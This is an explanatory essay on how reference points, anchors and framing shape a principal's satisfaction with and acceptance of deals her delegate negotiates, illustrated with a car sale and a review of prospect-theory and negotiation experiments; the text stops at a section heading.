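# Reference Points and Framing Effects in How Principals Judge Negotiated Deals

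## What is a reference point, and how does it enter the judgement of a deal?

People often have someone else bargain for them. An estate agent sells the house, a lawyer settles the claim, and in some cases an AI system now exchanges the offers. The person being represented is the principal, and the human or AI who negotiates and reports back is the agent. The principal then has to judge the result, and the price alone is rarely enough, because $9,000 for a used car is high or low only compared with some other figure.

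In psychology and economics, a reference point is the outcome against which a person compares a deal, so that the deal counts as a gain or a loss. The idea became prominent through research on gambles in the 1970s, and researchers have since applied it to wages, house sales and negotiation. It matters for delegation because the comparison can change while the terms stay the same. The terms are what the principal gets and gives up under the deal, however anyone describes it.

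### One car, four comparisons

Suppose a principal sends a delegate to sell her car. Her reservation price, the worst price she would accept rather than walk away, is $8,000. She hopes for $10,000, which is her target price (some researchers say aspiration level). The buyer opens with an offer of $7,500. Similar cars sell for $9,400. The delegate sells the car for $9,000.

Any of these four figures can act as the reference point. The sale price is $1,000 above the reservation price and $1,500 above the first offer, but $1,000 below the target and $400 below the going rate. A delegate who writes "I got you $1,000 more than your minimum" and one who writes "I came in $1,000 under your target" are both describing the same sale truthfully. Each has chosen a frame, a description that makes one reference point prominent without changing the terms. The reported reference point is the figure that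 the delegate gives the principal alongside the terms. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that different descriptions of one problem can lead people to different preferences. Such differences violate invariance, a basic rule of rational choice under which equivalent descriptions should produce the same preference.

For *How, when and why do negotiators use reference points?*, Mann, Warsitzka and colleagues interviewed 58 practitioners from business, labour and political negotiation about 61 cases. Earlier research had concentrated on goals, limits and the best alternative to an agreement, but the practitioners used a much wider range of reference points and frequently switched between them as the talks went on. They also used reference points to justify outcomes inside their own organisations, which is close to what a delegate does when reporting to a principal.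 Because the interviews were with negotiators, they provide less evidence about the people who receive such reports.

### Putting numbers on the comparison

The best-known account of what happens next is prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman first published in 1979 and revised in the 1990s. In the revised version, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, divide a choice into two phases. A person first forms a picture of the options, including where the neutral point lies, and then values the options as pictured. The valuation depends on x, the gap between the outcome and the reference point:

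v(x) = x^0.88 if x is zero or more

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is below zero

The exponent of 0.88 builds in what the two psychologists call diminishing sensitivity: each further dollar away from the reference point counts for a little less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. (How large that extra weight is, and whether it is always there, remains in dispute; Mellers, Yin and Berman (2022), in *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking in Judged Emotions*, note that studies of feelings have found losses stronger than, weaker than and equal to comparable gains.)

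For the reservation price, the gap is +$1,000, and 1,000^0.88 is about 436. For the target, the gap is −$1,000, so the same 436 is multiplied by −2.25. The other two rows are calculated the same way.

| Reference point | Figure | What $9,000 counts as | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation price | $8,000 | gain of $1,000 | +436 |
| Target price | $10,000 | loss of $1,000 | −982 |
| Buyer's first offer | $7,500 | gain of $1,500 | +624 |
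| Price of similar cars | $9,400 | loss of $400 | −439 |

The values are in units of the function, not dollars, so only their signs and relative sizes are meaningful. Falling $400 short of the going rate hurts about as much as beating the reservation price by $1,000 pleases. The gap to the first offer is 50% larger than the gap to the reservation price, but its value is only about 43% higher because of diminishing sensitivity.

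Tversky and Kahneman estimated the two parameters from a small experiment with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. On a typical trial, a student chose between a gamble and each of a series of sure sums. The researchers fitted the function to each student's choices and reported the median parameters. Loss aversion also shows in the raw answers. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a win of at least $202.

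Another pair of questions isolates the role of the reference point. In one, the worse outcome of an even gamble changed from a $20 loss to a $50 loss, and students wanted $62 more on the better outcome to make up for it. In the other, the experimenters added $70 to every outcome, so that nobody could lose money. The worse outcome again fell by $30, from a $50 gain to a $20 gain, but students wanted only $29 more on the better outcome. They wanted about twice as much to make up for a $30 drop when it increased a loss as when it reduced a gain.

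These figures do not measure a car seller's disappointment. The main gambles went no higher than $400, the students received a flat fee whatever they chose, and a completed sale has a certain outcome. The table shows the shape that the theory predicts, but its exact values would change with other estimates. The function also cannot determine which row of the table applies to the principal, and Tversky and Kahneman said that no formal theory of framing was available.

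### When several reference points are active

In a 1992 essay on negotiation, "Reference Points, Anchors, Norms, and Mixed Feelings", Kahneman argued that more than one reference point can be active at once. The car seller can be pleased that $9,000 is above her minimum and annoyed that it is below the market price. How much each comparison affects her judgement depends largely on which one has her attention.

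Researchers have proposed two ways people might combine several reference points when judging an outcome. In integration, a person merges the reference points into one and compares the outcome with that. In separation, a person compares the outcome with each reference point and then combines the resulting values. In *Multiple reference points in satisfaction and fairness assessment*, Ordóñez, Connolly and Coughlan studied how people react to an outcome when two reference points are present. Their results favoured separation, according to the course notes for Chicago Booth's *Foundations of Judgment and Decision Making* (2015).

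For the car, integration and separation give values of opposite sign. The four reference points average $8,725, so integration with equal weights makes the sale a gain of $275, worth about +140. Separation with equal weights averages the four values in the table, which gives about −90. The results differ because separation multiplies each shortfall by the loss weight of 2.25 before gains can offset it.

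Equal weights are a simplifying assumption. Putting half the weight on the target and splitting the rest equally among the other three reference points lowers the total to about −387, while putting half on the first offer instead raises it to about +148. The Chicago Booth notes list attention and recency among the factors that might determine the weights, but leave this as an open question for students.

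There is some experimental evidence that attention affects which reference point people use. Kahneman (1991), in a report on a research grant, described a series of studies with a colleague named Grant. Students saw three past scores for each of three people, in activities such as sport or sales, and then rated a new score from each person. They could compare it with that person's own record or with the whole group's, and a score could be good by one standard and poor by the other. In the first experiment, students had to pick out the middle of each person's three past scores before rating anything. When nobody told them which standard to use, about 81% of judgements on average followed the person's own record.

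The second experiment changed only how the warm-up task led students to look at the numbers. Students ranked all nine scores and wrote down the second, fifth and eighth highest. These were the same three numbers as before, because the three people's scores did not overlap, but the share of judgements based on the person's own record fell to 48%.

Kahneman also used the spread of ratings to test whether people blend two standards or pick one. Ratings should cluster in the middle if everyone blends, but split into separate groups if each person picks. The first experiment suggested picking, while the second gave some signs of blending. If a delegate's clients each pick a standard, the same report would delight some and disappoint others, whereas blending would leave most of them lukewarm. However, the participants were undergraduates rating other people's scores, with none of their own money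 at stake.

Bhatia and Golman (2018), in *Attention and Reference Dependence*, give attention an even larger role. In their model, a reference point affects a choice by drawing attention to the attributes associated with it, and no built-in asymmetry between gains and losses is needed. On this account, a seller who compares the deal with keeping the car would think more about what the car does for her, while one who compares it with the market would think more about money.

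### Anchors, and the two directions of influence

The buyer's $7,500 may also act as an anchor, an effect that Kahneman's essay separates from its effect as a reference point. An anchor is a number met early, such as a first offer, that pulls later estimates and offers towards it. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, describe anchoring as a pervasive bias that occurs even when the starting number is random and uninformative. The Chicago Booth notes distinguish reference points, which influence valuation, from anchors, which influence judgement. The $7,500 may therefore change what the seller thinks the car would fetch as well as how she feels about the price it did fetch.

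According to the notes, the rule is also hard to apply outside a laboratory. Their example is a finding that employees became twice as likely to exercise a stock option once the share price passed its twelve-month high. The old high may have served as a reference point, so that passing it felt like a gain, but the employees may also simply have expected the price to fall back.

Assimilation is the movement of a judgement towards a comparison figure. A seller assimilates, for example, if she would have valued her car at $9,200 but values it at $8,800 after hearing an offer of $7,500.

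Contrast occurs when a judgement moves away from a comparison figure. A seller shows contrast if they would have called $9,000 a good price but call it mediocre after learning that similar cars sell for $9,400.

Graeber and Enke (2026), in *Comparisons*, describe assimilation and contrast with one formula. Leaving other biases aside, a person's judgement is (1 − w) times the judgement she would have given without the comparison, plus w times the comparison figure. The weight w is positive for assimilation and negative for contrast. In the example of the $7,500 offer, w is about 0.24.

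Graeber and Enke also propose a rule for predicting the direction of the effect. Some comparison figures relate to an input, a fact taken as given in the judgement. Others relate to an output, which is an earlier answer to the same kind of question or its result. People who are unsure how to get from input to output use both as clues, and the two push the judgement in opposite directions. In one experiment, Graeber and Enke asked people for the lowest pay they would accept for a set amount of work. Participants asked for more after seeing that someone else had demanded high pay, and for less after seeing that someone else had faced a heavy workload. The rule fitted 101 of the 102 earlier papers that Graeber and Enke could classify, though they did the sorting themselves and concede that it was partly subjective. They also say that their account does not easily explain the effect of comparison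 figures that plainly carry no information.

The rule suggests that the same figure can pull one of the seller's judgements towards it and push another away. If she is asked what her car is worth, she can treat $9,400 as someone else's answer to the same question, and her estimate should rise towards it. If she is asked how good a price $9,000 is, she is rating a price, and the higher one beside it should make $9,000 look worse. Both effects make the sale less attractive. The buyer's $7,500 would do the reverse, lowering her estimate of the car's worth and making $9,000 look better. This extends the rule to negotiated deals, which Graeber and Enke did not test.

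In eight studies with 4,999 participants, Voichek and Novemsky found in *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast* that comparisons changed feelings about negative outcomes more than feelings about positive ones. Comparisons might therefore have more effect on a principal whose delegate has negotiated a repair bill than on one whose delegate has sold a car.

### Outcome utility and gain-loss utility

Prospect theory's value function covers gains and losses only. Taken literally, it would make a $9,000 sale measured against $8,000 exactly as good as a $2,000 sale measured against $1,000. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, repair this by adding a second component:

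u(c|r) = m(c) + n(c|r)

Here c is what the person gets and r is the reference point. The first term, m(c), is outcome utility, the value of what the deal delivers, which the two economists call consumption utility. The second, n(c|r), is gain-loss utility, the added pleasure or pain of comparing c with r. It depends on the difference between m(c) and m(r), so people feel gains and losses more keenly in things that matter more to them.

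Suppose a seller's outcome utility equals the price in dollars, each dollar of gain relative to the expected price adds half a point, and each dollar of loss subtracts a full point. These weights are only illustrative. If the price is $9,000, a seller who expected $8,000 has a total utility of 9,000 + 500 = 9,500, one who expected $9,000 has 9,000, and one who expected $10,000 has 9,000 − 1,000 = 8,000. Outcome utility is the same for all three, but a lower reference point leaves a person happier with the same outcome, which Kőszegi and Rabin prove as a general result.

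Kőszegi and Rabin also suggest that the reference point is what the person recently believed would happen, whereas most earlier work took it to be the status quo. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if $50,000 is far more than she earned before. Someone who misses a concert she had planned to attend feels worse than someone who never thought of going, although neither of them attends.

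Expectations can also be uncertain, as a principal's usually are while the delegate is still at work. The person then compares the outcome with each possibility, weighted by its likelihood. If the seller thought $8,000 and $10,000 equally likely, a price of $9,000 brings half of a 500-point gain over $8,000 and half of a 1,000-point loss against $10,000. Her total is 8,750, so she is slightly disappointed even though the price equals her average expectation. Kőszegi and Rabin say they know of no evidence on whether disappointment outweighs relief in such cases.

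The reference point depends on the beliefs a person held between first focusing on the decision and shortly before the outcome arrives. Someone who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-awaited $100 is not coming will still feel a loss. Similarly, a delegate who lowers the principal's hopes on the morning of the sale is probably too late to change the reference point.

The proposal also applies to the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more to give up a thing one owns than one would pay to get it. The usual explanation is that owners feel the sale as a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin predict that the effect should disappear among people who expect to trade, such as a shopkeeper selling her stock. A principal who has hired someone to sell her car presumably expects to part with it, so she might feel little loss when it sells but might well feel one if the sale fell through.

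Kőszegi and Rabin themselves call the assumption that expectations fully determine the reference point extreme. In the car example, it would mean that the target affected the seller's reference point only as far as she believed she would get it, and that a market price she first heard about after the sale had no effect.

### Satisfaction and endorsement

A principal's satisfaction with a finished deal is how she feels about it, while her endorsement is whether, on reflection, she judges it to be a deal to accept. Mann and colleagues note that negotiators' satisfaction differs from the economic outcome they achieve. Satisfaction also affects whether people keep to an agreement and whether they are willing to negotiate with the same party again.

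The comparisons in the table bear most directly on satisfaction. Endorsement depends on what the principal could have had instead, and the four figures are not equally useful for judging that. If sales at $9,400 mean that she could find another buyer at that price next week, she has a reason to turn down $9,000, and her reservation price of $8,000 was too low to begin with. Her target gives her no such reason, since it was only what she hoped for. Whether gain-loss utility should count in her verdict at all is disputed. But satisfaction and endorsement can clearly differ. A seller who had counted on $10,000 may be disappointed with $9,000 for weeks and still refuse the delegate's offer to call off the sale.

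## Why can a better price leave a principal less satisfied?

A car seller who hopes for $10,000 is likely to feel let down by $9,000. Her high target may also have helped her delegate get as much as $9,000, since negotiators who aim high tend to do better. In *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations*, Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler (2002) compared negotiators who focused on their target price with those who focused on a lower bound, such as their reservation price. Those who focused on their target reached objectively better deals but were less satisfied with them.

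In the last of their three experiments, Galinsky and colleagues reminded negotiators of their lower bound after the bargaining. The reminder made target-focused negotiators more satisfied, so they no longer felt worse about better results. *Disconnecting Outcomes and Evaluations*, an earlier version of the work with two experiments, used as the lower figure the negotiators' best alternative, meaning what they could get if the talks failed. In that version, the reminder came just before they rated their satisfaction.

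The reminder told the negotiators nothing new about the price or their alternatives, so the change in satisfaction must have come from the comparison. This is hard to reconcile with Kőszegi and Rabin's account, under which a figure that comes up after the sale should make no difference. Kahneman's emphasis on attention fits the result better. However, the negotiators were judging their own deals. A principal who reads about a deal has made none of the concessions and may mind them less.

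### Why aiming high helps and hurts

Heath, Larrick and Wu argued in 1999 that a goal works as a reference point in prospect theory's sense, dividing "the space of outcomes into a positive and negative region" (quoted in Mann et al.). A higher goal puts more of the possible prices in the negative region, where the value function is steeper.

The steeper slope gives a negotiator more reason to keep pushing. Suppose the buyer has offered $9,000 and might add another $100. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, that $100 is worth about 87 units to a seller who measures from a target of $10,000, but only about 38 to one who measures from a minimum of $8,000. The seller with the target also has more to regret if the buyer refuses, because she still sees $9,000 as a loss.

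In *First offers in negotiations*, Oesch and Galinsky link the opening offer to both better prices and lower satisfaction with them. People who focus on their target make more extreme opening offers than people who focus on their reservation price. More extreme openings lead to better final prices, but negotiators evaluate those prices less favorably. Oesch and Galinsky suggest that a negotiator may judge the final price against her own opening offer and see every concession as a loss. By that standard, a seller's delegate who opens at $11,000 and closes at $9,000 has given up $2,000, while one who opens at $9,200 and closes at $8,800 has given up only $400.

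### How much do targets and minimums matter?

Thompson (1995), in *The Impact of Minimum Goals and Aspirations on Judgments of Success*, measured how people with different goals feel about the same price. In her first experiment, 206 psychology students imagined selling a boat for $175,000 and a house for $225,000. She varied the minimum price for the boat and the target for the house. In a second experiment, 203 students imagined selling a property for $40,000, which was always halfway between the minimum and the target. All of them rated how successful they felt from 1 to 7.

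| Sale | Minimum | Target | Average feeling of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, $175,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | 5.22 |
| Boat, $175,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | 4.30 |
| Boat, $175,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 | 3.41 |
| House, $225,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 | 6.02 |
| House, $225,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 4.88 |
| House, $225,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 | 4.41 |
| Property, $40,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 | 4.58 |
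| Property, $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | 4.80 |
| Property, $40,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | 5.10 |

Raising either the minimum or the target made the same price feel like less of a success. The two effects were about equally large in the boat and house sales, where a $100,000 rise in the minimum lowered ratings by 1.81 points and the same rise in the target lowered them by 1.61.

In the property sale, a price of $40,000 is $30,000 above the minimum and $30,000 below the target of a student whose range is $10,000 to $70,000. For a student whose range is $30,000 to $50,000, it is only $10,000 from each. Students with the narrow range felt more successful, so the wide range's larger shortfall mattered more than its larger surplus. Thompson concluded that targets count for more than minimums, and suggested that people focus on what they would like rather than on what they would barely accept.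 Loss aversion would predict the same order. But the narrow and wide groups differed by only about half a point, and the group with the middle range did not differ reliably from either.

The scenarios also gave students a sensible reason to change their ratings. Thompson told them that the target was the highest price they could conceivably get in the current market and that the minimum was the least they could accept and still make a profit. Someone who sells a house for $225,000 when the market reaches $350,000 can reasonably think another buyer would have paid more. A boat owner whose minimum is $150,000 makes less profit at the same price than one whose minimum is $50,000. Some of the fall in the ratings may therefore reflect a correct judgement that the deal was worse. The effect of the reminder that Galinsky and colleagues gave is cleaner evidence that a comparison can change feelings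 by itself.

### What does a higher target have to earn?

In Thompson's third experiment, 190 students saw the same three ranges as in the property sale but no final price, and said how much they would ask for. Those with the highest target and lowest minimum asked for $42,167 on average, compared with $40,205 for those with the lowest target and highest minimum. She concluded that people with low aspirations are likely to settle for less and be satisfied, while people with high aspirations are likely to get more and be disappointed.

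Whether a higher target is worth the disappointment depends on how much it raises the price. With the illustrative weights used earlier, where each dollar of loss costs one point, the seller's total for a price P below a target T is

P − (T − P) = 2P − T

Suppose each extra dollar on the target adds k dollars to the price. The seller's total then changes by 2k − 1, so it rises only if k is more than one half. If raising the target from $9,000 to $10,000 lifts the price from $8,600 to $9,000, she receives $400 more, but her total falls from 8,200 to 8,000. With a loss weight of 2.25 instead of 1, each extra dollar on the target would have to add about 69 cents to the price to keep her total from falling.

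Thompson's figures suggest a much weaker effect. The highest target in her third experiment was $20,000 above the lowest, but the demands differed by less than $2,000, or about 10 cents per dollar of target. This is a rough guide, because the students named a demand instead of reaching a price, and their minimums fell as their targets rose. The calculation also assumes that disappointment should count. If only outcome utility matters, a seller should welcome any rise in price that a higher target brings.

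High targets also carry a risk of no deal. Mann and colleagues note that negotiators with high goals claim more, but that such goals encourage riskier behaviour and more often end in impasse. If a seller's delegate holds out for $10,000 and loses the buyer, the seller is left dissatisfied and without the money.

Mann and colleagues also report that Thompson later recommended that negotiators focus on their own goal while they bargain and on their best alternative once they have finished. With a delegate, one person can easily bargain with the goal in mind while another judges the deal against the alternative. But the advice would also suit a delegate who wants approval for a poor price. People normally accept only deals that beat their minimum, so almost any finished deal looks good beside it. Schaerer and colleagues have since tested whether a negotiator can deliberately shift the other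 side's attention to its minimum.

### Expectations

A person's target can differ from what they expect. The car seller may hope for $10,000 but think $9,200 is more likely. Oliver, Balakrishnan and Barry (1994) proposed a model in which negotiators form an expectation before the talks and judge the result by how far it departs from that expectation. According to *What makes negotiators happy?* (Novemsky and Schweitzer, 2004), Oliver et al. found that this gap correlated with satisfaction, and a series of mediation studies by Conlon and Ross found that people who set lower expectations were happier with what they got.

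Novemsky and Schweitzer tested the model again with 188 business students, who bargained in pairs over a used truck. Before they began, the students predicted the price they were most likely to agree on. Among those who reached a deal, buyers were more satisfied the further they beat their own prediction, but sellers' satisfaction was almost unrelated to how far they beat theirs. The price and its gap from the prediction together accounted for about 9% of the variation in buyers' satisfaction and 6% of the variation in sellers' satisfaction.

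This is weak support, although a prediction made before the talks may be a poor measure of what people expected by the end. Novemsky and Schweitzer point out that expectations shift during bargaining and can also affect the price. A delegate who regularly updates her principal may therefore change the figure the principal uses to judge the final deal.

### The opening offer

Researchers have shown repeatedly that an opening offer pulls the final price towards it. Across three experiments, *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) found that the side that made the first offer, whether buyer or seller, got the better price. *Predicting the outcome of a two-party price negotiation* (Buelens and Van Poucke, 2002) used 192 simulated negotiations between experienced managers. The buyer's and seller's intended opening offers accounted for more than 57% of the variation in the outcome.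 Because the managers chose these openings themselves, the study does not establish how much of that relationship is causal.

Oesch and Galinsky give two explanations for why an offer pulls the recipient's judgment toward it. Recipients use the offer to guess the other side's reservation price, which is sensible when they know little else. They also search their memories for facts that fit the number. For example, a high asking price for a car brings to mind its low mileage and luxury features, which then make the price seem reasonable.

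Northcraft and Neale showed in 1987 that list prices can similarly shift valuations of houses, including those by estate agents. According to HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, a high list price drew agents' attention to strengths such as spacious rooms or a new roof, and away from weaknesses such as a small yard or an old furnace. A principal who asks her estate agent whether a price is fair may therefore get an answer influenced by the list price.

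There is a limit to how much an opening offer can influence the price. Oesch and Galinsky describe an experiment in which the most effective openings lay outside the range of prices that both sides could accept, but not so far outside that the recipient ignored them. In the experiments by Galinsky and Mussweiler, the advantage of going first disappeared when the other negotiator thought about the opponent's alternatives, the opponent's reservation price or their own target, but not when they thought about their own best alternative. A delegate who keeps the target in mind is therefore less likely to be swayed by a low opening offer, but people are also most likely to be dissatisfied when they compare the result with their target.

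### The opening offer as a standard

Oesch and Galinsky conclude that first offers pull the agreed price toward them, but that people appear to evaluate the deal afterward by contrast with the first offer. This contrast counts against a negotiator who opened with an extreme offer.

A high list price should make the final price look better to a buyer by contrast, even if it leads her to pay more. Suppose she would pay $380,000 for a house if she saw no list price, and that a list price gets a weight of 0.25 in her judgement. With a list price of $400,000, she pays 0.75 × 380,000 + 0.25 × 400,000 = $385,000, a discount of $15,000. With a list price of $440,000, she pays $395,000, a discount of $45,000. She pays $10,000 more for the same house but gets a discount three times as large. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on her treating the list price as a serious standard.

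People who have faced extreme offers do not always enjoy the concessions that follow. *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014) argues that a negotiator without a good alternative may accept a mediocre deal after an extreme first offer, resent it and be less willing to deal with the same person again. Lipp reports two studies of counteroffers, a written scenario with 190 participants and an online negotiation with 212. More aggressive counteroffers lowered the subjective value of the negotiation for both sides.

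A principal who did not sit through the haggling might react differently. If her delegate reports that the buyer opened at $7,500 and ended at $9,000, she sees a $1,500 improvement. The low opening may also have led the delegate to settle for less, in which case she is pleased with a concession that is large because the buyer started low.

The absence of any concession can be disappointing too. In another 2002 paper, Galinsky, Seiden, Kim and Medvec described a customer who makes an offer for an oriental rug. In one version the shopkeeper accepts at once, and in the other the two trade offers before settling on the same price. People whose offer the shopkeeper accepted immediately were less satisfied. Such buyers think about what they might have paid if they had offered less. Oesch and Galinsky add that people with this experience were less inclined to make the first offer in a later negotiation,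 even though doing so is an advantage.

### What the other side got, and what other people paid

The figures so far all come from the negotiator's own side or from the offers. Novemsky and Schweitzer studied comparisons with other people. They call a comparison internal if it is with the other party to the deal, such as the buyer of one's car, and external if it is with someone outside it, such as another person who sold a similar car.

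In their first study, 354 students bargained over a used truck for up to 40 minutes. The experimenters then pretended to have forgotten a questionnaire and began the debriefing by asking one pair to reveal its price, which was usually $5,500 in some sessions and $4,500 in others. Buyers who heard the higher price were more satisfied, averaging 12.9 on the sum of two 11-point ratings, compared with 11.8 for buyers who heard the lower one. Sellers showed the reverse pattern, with the same two averages. Hearing one other pair's price shifted people's satisfaction with their own deals, though the difference is modest and would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test.

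The third study compared the two kinds of information directly. Novemsky and Schweitzer asked 265 people at a train station to imagine buying an old coin for $80 when they would have paid up to $110. Some learned that a friend had paid $100 or $60 for a nearly identical coin, and some learned that the seller would have accepted as little as $70 or $30. Some learned both, and some learned neither. The table shows their average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 9.

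| | Friend paid $100 | Friend's price unknown | Friend paid $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's minimum unknown | 7.31 | 5.68 | 4.41 |
| Seller would have taken $70 | 6.63 | 4.73 | 4.17 |
| Seller would have taken $30 | 3.83 | 3.10 | 3.80 |

Learning that the seller would have taken $30 lowered satisfaction the most, by 2.58 points when people knew nothing about what a friend had paid. Learning that a friend had paid $60 lowered it by 1.27 points. The missed saving was $50 in the first case and only $20 in the second, so the friend's price lowered satisfaction slightly more per dollar.

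A buyer who pays $80 for a coin when the seller would have accepted $70 has captured $30 of the $40 that the two had to share. Although this comparison favors the buyer, people who learned it were about one point less satisfied than people who learned nothing, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Hearing that a friend had paid more, however, clearly raised satisfaction.

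Novemsky and Schweitzer considered two explanations. Buyers might dislike taking more than their share, or the seller's minimum might make them think about the extra money they could have saved. Their fourth study, with 155 students, varied the seller's gain from the sale. Satisfaction averaged 3.62 when the seller gained as much as the buyer, 6.08 when the seller gained $10 and 6.87 when the seller gained nothing. Buyers were more satisfied the more the split favoured them, which points to missed savings as the explanation.

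In real bargaining, people seldom learn the other side's minimum. In their second study, Novemsky and Schweitzer asked students who had negotiated over a truck how well they thought they had done compared with others in the same role. The answers accounted for about 23% of the variation in buyers' satisfaction and 17% in sellers', while the agreed price accounted for 1% and 6%. Sellers were also less satisfied when they thought the buyer had gained a lot, but the seller's perceived gain made no reliable difference to buyers. The students answered the comparison question on the same questionnaire as the satisfaction questions, so some may have guessed that they had beaten the others because they were already pleased.

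Comparison with other people's deals therefore appears to weigh more when people judge a deal on what they normally know, but firm news that the other side would have conceded much more can outweigh it. In the fifth study, an independent valuation weakened the effect of this comparison. The study asked 202 airport passengers to imagine the coin purchase with or without an expert's appraisal. Without an appraisal, satisfaction was 5.94 if a friend had paid more and 3.31 if the friend had paid less. When the expert valued the coin at $120, the gap was smaller, with satisfaction at 7.41 and 5.80. When the valuation was $45, little more than half the purchase price, the coin was a bad buy either way, and the friend's price made no significant difference.

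The car seller might therefore become less satisfied with a sale she was happy with if she hears that the buyer could have gone to $9,800. Hearing that a neighbour got $8,600 for the same model might make her more satisfied, though less so if she has a reliable valuation.

### The mandate as a reference point

Some reference points exist before anyone makes an offer, because the principal puts them in the delegate's instructions, or mandate. A mandate may include a target, a limit or a range of acceptable prices, so a delegate often bargains with figures that someone else chose. In their interviews, Mann and colleagues traced negotiators' reference points to four sources: the negotiators themselves, their organisations, the two parties' work together and the wider environment.

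The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008 that when a buyer and a seller sign a contract before they know all the circumstances of the trade, the contract determines what each side feels entitled to. If the contract allows a range of prices, each side may feel entitled to the price in that range that suits it best and resent a less favorable one. A resentful party may respond by shading, which means keeping to the letter of the contract while performing less well than it could.

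Suppose the contract allows any price from $8,000 to $10,000. At $9,000, the seller gets $1,000 less than the highest price allowed, and the buyer pays $1,000 more than the lowest. At $9,500, the seller's shortfall is $500 and the buyer's is $1,500. The total is $2,000 in both cases, so choosing a different price within the range only moves resentment from one side to the other. Narrowing the range reduces the total resentment, but a fixed price may make the trade impossible if costs or demand change.

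Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder published a laboratory test of the theory in 2011. Buyers could offer contracts with a fixed price or a range of prices, and sellers later decided whether to deliver normal or lower quality. Lower quality hurt the buyer and cost the seller something, so a seller who cared only about money would not have chosen it. Sellers nevertheless chose it more often under contracts with a price range than under fixed-price contracts, as the theory predicts.

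Unlike these contracts, a mandate is between the principal and her own delegate, not the other side. If the theory carries over, a seller who writes "anything between $8,000 and $10,000" may feel entitled to $10,000 and regard $9,000 as a failure. She cannot punish the buyer for this, but she can pay the delegate late or hire someone else next time. Thompson's property sale gives some indirect support, since students with a narrow range felt more successful at $40,000 than students with a wide one. A narrow mandate would give the car seller less reason for disappointment, but a delegate told not to go below $8,800 would have to refuse $8,700 even if prices had fallen since.

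## Do gain and loss wording and ownership change which terms people accept?

A seller who tells her delegate not to go below $8,800 has stated the lowest price she will accept. People set such limits differently depending on how the question is worded and whether they already own what is for sale. If comparing an offer with a reference point changes what a principal accepts, and not only how she feels about a finished deal, she can lose the deal itself, because an offer she turns down may not come back.

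### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although its outcome was the same in both versions.

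Diminishing sensitivity can explain the switch. Saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain rescue beats a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better. Loss aversion isn't needed to explain the switch, because the outcomes within each version are all gains or all losses, and any extra weight on losses applies equally to both programmes.

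Richard Klein and a large group of colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 for a project called Many Labs, with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples. The switch reappeared, but with a standardised effect of about 0.6, compared with about 1.1 in 1981. An effect of 0.6 is roughly equivalent to 63% of people choosing the certain option under one wording and 37% under the other. Anton Kühberger's 1998 review pooled 136 papers on many kinds of framing and found an average effect of about 0.3, which corresponds to a split of about 57% and 43%. Some researchers say that a speaker's choice of wording gives listeners information, which would make the switch less irrational than it looks.

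In a negotiation, accepting the current offer is the safe choice and holding out for a better one is the gamble. Neale and Bazerman (1992) make this connection in *Negotiating Rationally* and describe a business version of the problem, in which an executive must close three plants and cut 6,000 jobs unless she finds another plan. About 76% of managers chose the safe plan when it was described as saving one plant and 2,000 jobs, but only about 22% chose it when it was described as losing two plants and 4,000 jobs. A lawyer could describe a $200,000 offer on a $600,000 claim as $200,000 secured or as $400,000 given up, and clients should be more likely to accept it when they hear the first description.

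### Terms judged one at a time

Most deals have several terms, and a delegate can present them together or separately. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 problems, 150 students made two choices at once. In the first, 84% chose a certain gain of $240 over a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a certain loss of $750.

Together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so they are $10 better whether the person wins or loses. Of the students, 73% picked the worse pair and 3% picked the better one. When the experimenters showed another 86 students the combined gambles, all of them chose the better pair. A modified version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern in the separate choices.

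Suppose a contractor's delegate brings her a deal that lets her choose the payment and penalty terms. She may take a guaranteed fee over a larger uncertain one, then risk an uncapped penalty to avoid a certain deduction. She could reject the resulting package at once if her delegate added up the terms.

Wording can also make a conditional gain look certain. When students chose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, 78% took the sure $30. When a second group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, 42% chose the $30. A third group played a two-stage game with a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they could have either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game began, so their overall chances were again 25% and 20%, but 74% chose the $30. Most of them apparently judged the second stage as if they had already reached it. A client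 who reads "you are guaranteed $30,000 once the buyer's loan comes through" may likewise treat the $30,000 as certain.

### Cutting expenses or raising profit

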